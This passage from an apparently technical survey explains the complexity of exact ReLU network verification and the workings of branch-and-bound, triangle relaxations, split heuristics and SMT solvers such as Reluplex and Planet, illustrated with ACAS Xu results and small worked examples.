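A more exact tool is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the unproven assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Froese and colleagues study positivity, the question of whether a network with one output gives a value above 0 for some input. They prove that for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2, positivity for ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by d. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm solves it in f(d)·N^(o(d)) steps, whatever the function f. Both results hold even if all biases are 0.

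For one hidden layer, the proof starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has one input per colour, whose value encodes the chosen node of that colour. The number of inputs therefore depends only on k, however many nodes the graph has, whereas in the 3-SAT reduction it grows with the formula.

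Every node gets a whole number from a set in which all pairwise sums differ, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, so the sum of two nodes' numbers identifies the edge between them. The network adds up two kinds of spikes, each made from three ReLUs. For each colour, a function equals 1 when the input matches the number of a node of that colour and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/8. For each pair of colours, another function equals 1 when the sum of the two inputs matches the sum for an edge and falls to 0 within 1/4.

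Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The input (2, 4) scores 1 for each node and 1 for the edge, a total of 3. The input (1, 8) picks two nodes with no edge between them and scores 2. The input (1, 5) has the same sum as the edge, 6, but no blue node has the number 5, so it also scores 2. In general, the maximum is k + k(k−1)/2 if a suitable choice of nodes exists and at least 1 lower if not. After subtracting a suitable constant, the output can be positive only if such a choice exists.

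With more hidden layers, the network built in the reduction can evaluate logical formulas directly. Its k inputs specify which variables are true, and successive layers compute the formula's alternating levels of "and" and "or". The problem therefore becomes hard for higher levels of the W-hierarchy as depth increases.

Froese and colleagues also show that positivity is NP-hard even for a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. One input can encode many choices because layers can fold its range repeatedly. The function 1 − |2x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 1], and applying it ten times gives 1,024 straight pieces. For a fixed number of inputs, they derive a lower bound on running time whose exponent grows in proportion to ℓ. They call enumeration essentially optimal because of this bound and the one for fixed depth. An algorithm might improve the constants in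 the exponent, but under the hypothesis it can't remove the dependence on either d or ℓ.

### Random noise on the weights

Perhaps hard networks are so finely tuned that a slight random change to their weights would make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on some specially constructed LPs but fast on average once a little noise is added to them. Smoothed analysis takes the worst-case instance and measures the average running time over small random perturbations of it.

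The technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies this to verification. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, then cuts the result off at −2 and 2 and rounds it to a fine grid so that it stays rational. The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Under this assumption, no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ for every starting network. This already holds at σ = 2^(−11), about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron and starting weights between −1 and 1.

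The reduction from the previous section would not be enough to prove this, because its output differs by only 1 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and the combined noise on thousands of weights could exceed that. Soltanalian starts instead from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. He encodes each clause with four ReLUs, so that a clause adds 1/3 to the output if it holds and nothing if it fails. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 in the satisfiable case and at most 3m/10 otherwise. A threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

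At this noise level, the proof's bound on the average change in output from the noise is about 0.009·m, while the margin is about 0.017·m. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem with high probability.

The theorem shows that verification can be hard even without fine-tuned coincidences between weights. It still concerns the worst starting network, so it doesn't establish that trained networks are hard to verify. It also doesn't rule out that much larger noise would make verification easy.

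### Approximate answers

The 3-SAT reduction also rules out polynomial-time estimates of the maximum with an error below 1/2, unless P = NP. Without any noise, Soltanalian's construction extends this to errors that grow with the network, because any estimate with an error below m/60 would separate the two kinds of formula.

Estimating the maximum within a given factor is no easier. Froese and colleagues prove that for every fixed depth with at least one hidden layer, approximating the maximum over a region with linear constraints within any multiplicative factor is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the number of inputs. Their earlier work had established NP-hardness. The proof uses the fact that even a very crude approximation shows whether the maximum is positive. If the true maximum is 1, an estimate within a factor of 1,000 is at least 0.001, and if the true maximum is 0 or less, so is the estimate. In 2018,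 Weng and others showed that verification is hard to approximate for networks with one output, but their result required an unlimited number of layers, according to the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues.

Verifiers compute approximate bounds in polynomial time, which these theorems allow. In the worked example, bounding each neuron separately gave an upper bound of 4, while the true maximum was 2. If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a polynomial-time method that guarantees a bound close to the true maximum on every network. A sound polynomial-time method must therefore sometimes return a loose bound and leave the query undecided.

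### Robustness and uncertain weights

Practical queries often ask about local robustness. Wurm's 2024 paper shows that this problem is in coNP when distance from the given input is measured by either the largest change to any one coordinate or the sum of all the changes. The proof again works by guessing phases and solving an LP. With Euclidean distance, the region has a curved boundary, so the check is no longer an LP and the proof no longer applies.

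Local robustness is coNP-complete, like verification in general. We can prove that it is coNP-hard with the 11-ReLU network from the previous section. The network's inputs range over [0, 1], so they cover every point within 1/2, in each coordinate, of the centre, where all inputs are 1/2. We can turn the network into a classifier with two outputs, the original output y and the constant 3/2. At the centre, y is 0, so the classifier picks the constant's label. If the formula is satisfiable, y reaches 2 somewhere in the region and the label changes. If it isn't, y never exceeds 1 and the label stays the same. The 2024 paper also translates local robustness into the question of whether the outputs stay within a given distance of their original values, which is coNP-complete for the same reason.

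The complexity does change if the weights are uncertain. Memory errors, radiation and analogue hardware can alter a network's weights after training. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that when each weight may take any value in a given interval, deciding whether some choice of weights leads to a bad output is ∃R-complete. The class ∃R, short for "existential theory of the reals", contains the problems that translate in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and researchers generally expect it to be larger.

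When the weights are known, a neuron multiplies unknown values by constants, so all its constraints are linear once the phases are fixed. This changes when the weights are also unknown, because the neuron then multiplies two unknowns. If a weight w and a value v have to satisfy w·v = 2 and w = v, for example, both must be √2 or both −√2, so the certificate based on phases and an LP no longer works. Wurm's reduction starts from a problem whose constraints all have the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. Neurons can already add, and unknown weights let them express the products as well.

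The result holds even for linear networks, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, so the hardness does not come from ReLUs. It also holds if the intervals shrink at any fixed polynomial rate as the instance grows. Soltanalian's noise changes the weights once, before verification, so the verifier works on a network with known weights, whereas the problem in Wurm's 2026 paper covers all the weights in the intervals at once.

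### Trained networks and small regions

A proof of hardness for networks with four neurons per layer, or with three weight values, shows that some networks of that kind are hard to verify. No theorem in this section is specifically about trained networks. Training might favour networks that are easy to verify, but nobody has described trained networks precisely enough to prove or refute this.

Restricting inputs to a small region, as robustness queries usually do, does not make verification easy in general. Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard for every choice of input set that contains an open set, such as a tiny box. In a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to 0 as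 we like. A box around 0 with sides of a millionth is therefore as hard to search as the whole space. Changing the biases of the first layer extends this argument to boxes elsewhere.

In this argument, however, the output shrinks along with the input, so a difference of 1 becomes a difference of a millionth unless the weights grow to compensate. A trained network with moderate weights need not behave like this when the property being checked holds by a comfortable margin.

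The difficulty also depends on whether the region or the network is chosen first. In the proof, an adversary designs the network to suit a given region, whereas in practice the network comes first. If no neuron is exactly at its switching point for a given input, then every neuron is stable in a small enough region around that input, and the query becomes a single LP. As the region grows, more neurons become unstable and need case splits. The number of unstable neurons at region sizes of practical interest has to be measured.

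## Why case splitting takes most of the time

A solver that splits on phases works through a tree of cases. The original query is at the top, and each split gives a case two children. A leaf is a case that the solver has closed by proving that it contains no counterexample. The solving time is therefore

(number of cases visited) × (average time per case).

Testing a case usually means solving an LP with a few constraints per neuron, so the time per case grows at most polynomially with network size. But the number of cases can grow exponentially, because the complete tree for U unstable neurons has 2^U leaves and 2^(U+1) − 1 nodes. Stable neurons make the LPs larger but never need a split.

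The time per case still matters because it determines how much of the tree a solver can search. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports LP times for two networks that classify handwritten digits. An LP took 0.17 seconds on the network with 1,226 ReLUs and more than 2 seconds on the one with 4,804. At 2 seconds each, a solver can finish 1,800 LPs in an hour, fewer than the 2,047 nodes in the complete tree for ten neurons. Solvers therefore have to close most cases long before fixing every phase.

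### The triangle relaxation

To close a case early, a solver needs a bound that is valid while some phases are still open. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, obtained one by replacing each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities. Let z be the value before activation, h the output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u. Two of the inequalities follow directly from h = max(0, z):

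- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z

The other one limits h from above. The graph of ReLU bends only upwards, so between l and u it never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). This line has slope u/(u − l), which gives

- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It contains every pair (z, h) that the neuron can produce, along with many that it can't. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −u·l/(u − l). For bounds of −2 and 2, the largest error is 1. For bounds of −0.1 and 3, it is about 0.1, so a neuron that is almost stable adds little error.

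If the LP with these triangles has no solution that gives a bad output, then no input to the real network gives one either. Ehlers applied this test to partial phase patterns. When the LP is infeasible with k of the U unstable neurons fixed, the solver can discard all 2^(U−k) ways of completing the pattern.

When the LP has a solution, the solver splits a neuron into two cases. In each case, one exact linear piece replaces that neuron's triangle relaxation. As *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains, removing the relaxation tightens the bound. The worked example shows that the bound may not improve in one of the two cases.

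### The split tree of the worked example

The network computes y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The property to verify is y < 2.5. Both z1 and z2 range over [−2, 2], so the upper edge of each triangle gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1.

Adding the two upper edges gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which is at most 3. That improves on the bound of 4 from adding the neurons' separate maxima, but it doesn't settle the query. Splitting z1 and then z2 does:

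| Case | Bound on y | Largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | split z1 |
| z1 inactive | z2/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| z1 active | z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 | split z2 |
| z1 active, z2 active | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |
| z1 active, z2 inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |

Making z1 active doesn't improve the bound. At (1, 1), z1 is 2 and z2 is 0, and z2's triangle still allows an output of 1 where the true output is 0.

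The tree has five nodes, while a complete tree would have seven. Its three leaves cover all four phase patterns because the leaf with z1 inactive covers two of them. With only two neurons, the tree saves nothing over solving one LP for each of the four patterns. The benefit comes in larger networks, where a case that closes with 20 neurons unsplit eliminates about a million patterns at once.

The LP solution can also reveal a counterexample. In the root case, one solution has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Running the real network on that input gives y = 2, which is allowed here. If the threshold were 2, this input would be a counterexample and the search would end without a split. An unsatisfiable query can't end this way because it has no counterexample.

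### Split counts for the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks provided the first large set of split counts. The system gives an unmanned aircraft one of five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The scores used to choose an instruction originally filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and the 45 networks that replace it take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 50.

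Checking every combination of phases in such a network would mean 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. In their 2017 experiments, Katz and colleagues needed far fewer. One property they tested requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks with 1,522,384 splits in 394,517 seconds, and ran out of time on the other four. Each proof took about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours on average. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, and a complete tree of that depth would have about 10^14 leaves.

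Most of the variation in running time came from the number of splits. To prove that the networks never report "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, Reluplex needed about 570 splits and 5 minutes per network. Another property, checked on a single network, took 548,496 splits and 50 hours. The second property needed almost a thousand times as many splits per network, but each split took 0.33 seconds on average, compared with 0.52 seconds for the first. One result in the same set was an exception, with 88,388 splits in only 463 seconds.

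Reluplex postpones splits and keeps tightening bounds. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the others. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on eight simple queries. Gurobi quickly solved the three that needed no splits and failed to finish any of the other five within four hours.

### Unstable neurons and search

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked the robustness of image classifiers around each test image in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their solver branches on a 0/1 variable for each unstable neuron and solves one LP per node of the search tree. The table gives per-image averages for four networks. The first three classify handwritten digits and the last classifies colour photographs.

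| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong labels ruled out early | Nodes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to have tight LP bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Same layout, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 750 | 136 |
| One hidden layer, trained with another kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 4,641 | 312 |
| Residual network, trained to have tight LP bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 of 9 | 41 | 15 |

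The first two networks have the same number of ReLUs, but the one with more unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. It also had more wrong labels left to check, so unstable neurons may not explain the whole difference. Their number doesn't reliably predict solve time on its own. The residual network has by far the most unstable neurons but took only 15 seconds per image, because its bounds were usually tight enough to answer the query with little or no branching. Tjeng and colleagues stopped each solve after 1,200 seconds, so the averages for the second and third networks understate the time a complete search would take.

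In a more controlled experiment, Tjeng and colleagues kept the first network and its queries but calculated the neuron bounds for the whole input space instead of the small region around each image. The average number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650, and search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Looser bounds leave more neurons unstable and also make their triangles larger.

Case splitting takes most of the time on only some queries. For the first network, the solver spent 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds calculating bounds and answered more than 95% of the queries without branching. Even for the adversarially trained network, the median number of nodes was 0. But one query in a hundred needed more than 20,000 nodes, and the largest search reached 50,360. Most of the search happens on a small minority of hard queries, and a solver runs out of time on those.

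Hardware and solvers have improved since these measurements, but the method has changed less. Elsaleh and colleagues describe most modern verifiers as combining case splits with bound propagation, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls branch and bound the state of the art.

### Why better triangles are not enough

If the relaxation were tight enough, no splits would be necessary. But for fixed bounds l and u, the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's graph, so no convex constraint on z and h alone can improve on it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a large family of fast verifiers can't produce tighter bounds than the LP that uses a triangle for every unstable neuron. The family includes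 methods that work with the dual of the LP, a companion problem whose solutions also give valid bounds.

They then measured how good this best possible bound is, which took more than 22 CPU-years. They solved LPs to find the bounds of every hidden neuron and then solved the final LP exactly. One of their networks has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, these methods gave the following upper limits on the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify:

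- a fast approximation of the LP: 71%
- the exact LP with triangles: 62%
- a MIP solver with up to an hour per image: 34%

The MIP solver therefore proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images where the best triangle relaxation could not. The severity of the barrier depends heavily on training. For a network with the same layout but trained to have tight LP bounds, the triangle limit was 17% and the exact answer was 14%.

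Salman and colleagues also compared the largest perturbation they could certify with the smallest one at which an attack succeeded. On handwritten digits, the smallest successful attack was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest certified perturbation for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. They used only ten images, and part of the gap may exist because the attack missed smaller counterexamples. The MIP results don't depend on an attack, since the solver proved robustness for the additional images.

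The triangles are loose partly because each uses only the range of z and ignores how z depends on the inputs. In the worked example, z1 is x1 + x2, and x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, since 1 + x2 is at least x1 + x2 and at least 0. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without splitting, whereas the triangles gave only y ≤ 3.

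Each of these inequalities still concerns a single neuron. Tjeng and colleagues had noted that knowing how z depends on bounded variables allows extra constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) built verification algorithms on a tighter single-neuron relaxation, and the fast one outperformed the strongest method that relies on triangles alone. The barrier therefore applies to the triangle relaxation, not to every method that treats neurons one at a time. But finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as the original query, so a complete verifier that uses weaker relaxations still has to split cases.

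### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of splits can change the size of the tree enormously, because some splits make the bound much tighter while others create two cases that are almost as hard as the original. A solver could find the best split by solving the LPs for every candidate, but with hundreds of unstable neurons this would take more time than the split saves.

Bunel and colleagues proposed a cheap estimate, called BaBSR. For each unstable neuron, it calculates a score from two quantities:

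1. The height of the neuron's triangle at z = 0, which is −u·l/(u − l), multiplied by the neuron's estimated influence on the output bound. This part counts only if the bound depends on the triangle's upper edge.
2. The change in the contribution of the neuron's bias when its phase becomes fixed.

The solver splits the neuron with the largest score. In the worked example, the two neurons tie because there are no biases and both triangles have height 1. If one neuron had bounds of −0.1 and 3 instead, its score would be about a tenth as large for the same influence.

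The calculation scores all neurons in one backward pass through the network. It takes little compute because it ignores the effect of a split on earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues found that this effect was usually small when the weights in each layer had similar magnitudes. When all scores are close to 0, the ranking is uninformative, and they suggest another method, such as a random choice that avoids sparsely connected layers.

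*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes BaBSR as particularly effective on larger networks and tries to improve both its scores and its bounds. Research on the choice continues in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which extends an existing selection rule.

Doing more work per case can reduce the total time if it makes the tree small enough. On 20 ACAS Xu queries, the best method of Bunel and colleagues took 1.81 seconds per node, against 0.30 for Reluplex. Yet on the full set of 188 queries, it solved 98.4% within one hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Reluplex used a slower LP solver, though it was faster per node even so. The new method needed far fewer cases because it recalculated the bounds of all neurons after every split, which kept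 shrinking its triangles.

For large convolutional networks, recalculating every bound with LPs takes too long. BaBSR therefore uses looser neuron bounds and solves one LP for the final bound of each case. Many newer tools replace even that LP with bound propagation, which lets them process more cases, often on GPUs.

### Splitting the input region

The best method on the ACAS Xu queries split the input region instead of neuron phases, halving the range of one input to make two smaller boxes. A smaller box gives tighter bounds in every layer, so a single split can stabilise several neurons and shrink the triangle relaxations of the rest.

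This method also solves the worked example. With x1 in [−1, 0], the triangle bound is 4/3, which closes the case. With x1 in [0, 1], z1 and z2 range over [−1, 2], and the bound is 8/3, still above 2.5. Halving [0, 1] gives bounds of 1.8 for [0, 0.5] and 2.4 for [0.5, 1], so both cases close. This tree also has five nodes, but with x1 in [0.5, 1] both neurons are still unstable, and the case closes because the triangles are smaller.

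The choice of input matters here too. A simple rule is to halve the longest side of the box. After the first split, x1 has a range of length 1 and x2 has one of length 2, so this rule splits x2. Both resulting boxes have a bound of exactly 2.5, which doesn't rule out a bad output, so each needs another split and the tree has nine nodes. Bunel and colleagues' better rule is to estimate the bounds for each possible split and choose the input that most improves the bound on the worse half. After the first split, that input is x1 again. On the ACAS Xu networks, this change alone accounted for a significant part of the improvement.

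Input splitting suits these networks because they have only five inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes, compared with 2^784 for a 784-pixel image. Halving one pixel's range also tends to change the bounds very little, and comparing the possible splits takes longer when there are more inputs. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only phases, noting that input splitting is inefficient in high dimensions.

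Another advantage of phase splitting is that it must end once every unstable neuron has a fixed phase. Input splitting may never finish, because a box of real numbers can always be halved again. This can happen when the bounds are imperfect and the true maximum lies exactly at the edge of the set of bad outputs.

### Proved limits on the size of the tree

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, so it doesn't by itself prove that these trees must be large. But for a particular way of splitting and bounding, one can sometimes prove, without assuming P ≠ NP, that the tree grows exponentially.

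Take n separate copies of the network from the worked example, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The true maximum is 2n, so the total always stays below 2n + 0.5. Suppose a solver tries to prove this bound by splitting phases, and bounds each case using only triangles, the input region and the phases chosen so far.

A copy adds 3 to the bound when neither of its neurons is fixed, or when one is fixed as active and the other is still open. The solver can lower this to 2 only by fixing one neuron as inactive or both as active. If both are inactive, the copy adds 0.

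We can ignore every case in which some copy has two inactive neurons. In the remaining cases, each copy adds at least 2, so if any copy adds 3, the bound is at least 2n + 1 and the case stays open. The solver must therefore split every copy at least once. The first split in a copy leaves two cases that we haven't ignored, and each later split leaves at least one, so the tree has at least 2^n leaves. For 40 copies, or 80 neurons, that is about a trillion leaves.

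Yet this query is easy. Maximising each copy separately and adding the results solves it, and the tighter inequalities above immediately give a bound of 2n. The lower bound of 2^n leaves applies only to this method of case splitting, so it would hold even if P = NP.

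## How SMT solvers handle ReLUs

A solver using the search trees in the previous section checks one case at a time. Once it has shown that a case contains no counterexample, it keeps nothing from that work. Since the 1990s, solvers for logical formulas such as 3-SAT have instead recorded the reason a case failed as a new clause, which can rule out other cases that would fail for the same reason. SMT solvers extend this idea to arithmetic. How much it helps with ReLU networks depends mostly on how short the recorded reasons are.

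### The DPLL(T) loop

Most SMT solvers follow an architecture called DPLL(T). DPLL is a search method for logical formulas, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for the theory that the formula also uses, which here is linear arithmetic over the real numbers. In a query on a ReLU network, a SAT engine chooses phases and a theory solver checks the arithmetic. Together they repeat four steps:

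1. The SAT engine guesses the phase of a neuron that is still open. Each guess starts a new decision level.
2. If some clause has only one literal left that could make it true, the engine sets that literal to true. It repeats this until no such clause remains.
3. The theory solver tests whether the linear constraints for the chosen phases can all hold. It may also report further phases that follow from them.
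4. If there is a contradiction, the engine works out which guesses caused it, adds a clause that forbids this combination, and undoes guesses until the combination is gone.

The query is satisfiable if the solver has assigned every neuron a phase and the theory solver finds the resulting constraints consistent. It is unsatisfiable if the solver reaches a contradiction with no guesses left to undo.

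Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example of the fourth step. Suppose the solver already has four clauses about five neurons:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

The engine has guessed at level 3 that neuron 5 is inactive, and it now guesses at level 6 that neuron 1 is active. The first three clauses then make neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which violates the last clause. The engine traces the violation back to these two guesses and adds the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", which prevents it from trying that pair of phases again. Because the guesses at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to the violation, the engine returns straight to level 3, where neuron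 5 is still inactive and the new clause makes neuron 1 inactive too.

### Why a general solver enumerates phase patterns

The simplest way to use an existing SMT solver is to write each ReLU as an "or" of two cases, or equivalently as an if-then-else expression in which h equals z if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. But the theory solver receives only linear constraints, and until the engine chooses a phase, no linear constraint connects h to z.

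In the worked example, y = h1 + h2 and a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5. If the engine makes neuron 1 inactive, then h1 = 0, but h2 can still take any value, including 2.5. The theory solver finds no contradiction until the engine also sets neuron 2's phase, so it has to refute all four patterns separately. Each refutation uses both phases, so each learned clause has two literals and excludes only the pattern just refuted. Learning therefore doesn't reduce the number of patterns to check. In larger networks, too, the solver can end up trying every pattern.

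Katz and colleagues saw this behaviour when they gave four SMT solvers the eight simple ACAS Xu queries on which they also tried Gurobi, with four hours for each query. All eight had counterexamples. Yices and MathSAT found two each, CVC4 and Z3 found none, and Reluplex found all eight, each within 93 seconds. The encoding may not be the only cause of the four solvers' poor results, since they also use exact arithmetic, which is much slower than rounded arithmetic. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that CVC5, the successor to CVC4, still solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

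### Repairing ReLUs instead of splitting them

Reluplex avoids the explicit "or" by making ReLU a basic constraint. It extends simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex".

Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its bounds. Throughout the search, the equations hold but some variables may be out of bounds. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of non-basic variables. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then recalculate the basic ones from the equations. To change a basic variable, it first pivots, rewriting the equations so that this variable trades places with a non-basic one. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed, the constraints contradict each other.

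Reluplex represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, z and h. The equations of one layer determine z, and the next layer uses h. During the search, h may differ from ReLU(z), just as a variable may be out of bounds. The solver works in this order:

1. Move all variables within their bounds, using ordinary simplex steps.
2. If a ReLU is broken, meaning that h is not max(0, z), repair it by setting z to h or h to max(0, z). This may need a pivot first.
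3. If the repair has pushed another variable out of bounds, go back to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five such repairs or pivots, split it into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z ≤ 0.

The search succeeds when every variable is within its bounds and no ReLU is broken. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment. Some limit is necessary because repairing one ReLU can break another, and repairing that one can break the first again, so the search could loop forever. With a limit, the search must end, since each ReLU needs at most one split on any path through the tree.

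They illustrate the method with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs, where z1 = x, z2 = −x and y = h1 + h2. They describe it as a network that returns its input. The equations actually give the absolute value of x, but this makes no difference here, because the query allows only x in [0, 1]. It asks whether y can lie in [0.5, 1]. To keep the equations true at every step, Reluplex gives each one an extra variable that records its error and has to end up at 0. All variables start at 0:

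| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not h1 + h2 |
| Pivot and raise h1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 is not ReLU(z1) |
| Repair by raising z1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 is not x |
| Pivot and raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z2 is not −x |
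| Pivot and lower z2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The search ends with the counterexample x = 0.5 after one ReLU repair and no splits. This query is very easy because x is never negative, so its range alone determines the phases of both ReLUs. The same steps also work when the range leaves the phases undetermined, and the solver can then reach a counterexample without trying both phases of any neuron.

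To prove a property, however, the solver has to show that the linear constraints contradict each other. Repairs can't do this, so the solver needs splits or tighter bounds.

### Tightening bounds and undoing splits

The equations that simplex uses also limit how large or small each variable can be. If an equation expresses a variable v as a sum of terms c·w, one for each non-basic variable w, then v is at least

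(sum of c·l(w) over terms with c > 0) + (sum of c·u(w) over terms with c < 0),

where l(w) and u(w) are the lower and upper bounds of w. Swapping l and u gives an upper bound for v. When tighter bounds on z leave a neuron only one possible phase, the solver fixes that phase without a split. A lower bound above 0 on h also shows that the neuron must be active.

This is enough to solve the worked example. Since z2 is at most 2, so is h2. A counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5, and y = h1 + h2, so h1 = y − h2 ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Neuron 1 must therefore be active, and by the same argument so must neuron 2. When both are active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so there is no counterexample. The tree in the previous section needed two splits because it used the bad-output condition only to test each case, not to fix phases.

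This reasoning weakens quickly as neurons are added. If we place two copies of the network side by side and ask whether their total can reach 4.5, the other three neurons can contribute up to 6, so we learn only that h1 is at least −1.5, which doesn't determine its phase. A larger network usually needs some splits before tightening has much effect. Each split adds a bound that can fix the phases of other neurons. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the rest this way.

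Ordinary simplex solvers tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. Reluplex does more tightening because each ReLU eliminated this way can save a split. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and used all the equations to tighten bounds once every few thousand pivots.

Sometimes tightening gives a variable a lower bound that exceeds its upper bound. The current case then contains no counterexample, and the solver has to undo at least its latest split. Katz and colleagues describe a search with eight nested splits in which the fifth causes a contradiction that the solver detects only after the eighth. No choice of phases in splits 6, 7 and 8 can remove it, so the solver undoes all three at once and changes the phase in split 5. If the solver didn't trace the contradiction to split 5, it would also try the other phases of splits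 8, 7 and 6 and find the same contradiction each time, perhaps after further splits.

Reluplex can pass its splits to a SAT engine through splitting on demand, in which the theory solver sends the engine a split when one is needed. Duong and colleagues argue that relying heavily on this mechanism gives up much of what makes SMT solvers fast, including clause learning. The engine handles only the neurons that the theory solver sends it to split, so most of the reasoning about phases happens outside the engine, which can't record it.

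### Planet and Marabou

Planet, Ehlers's 2017 tool, uses a SAT solver to choose phases and tests each partial pattern with the triangle LP from the previous section. Unlike the if-then-else encoding, the triangles limit every neuron's output from the start. In the worked example, making neuron 1 inactive lowers the upper bound on y to 2, so the LP has no solution with y ≥ 2.5. The resulting clause, "neuron 1 is active", has one literal and excludes two of the four patterns.

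After many splits, it is harder to tell which phases caused the contradiction. A solver can drop one phase and solve the LP again, leaving that phase out of the clause if there is still no solution. This can take one extra LP for every phase on the path. Isac and colleagues note that Planet's method of finding clauses requires repeated calls to an LP solver. The method reduces the total number of LPs only if the clauses save more than it takes to find them.

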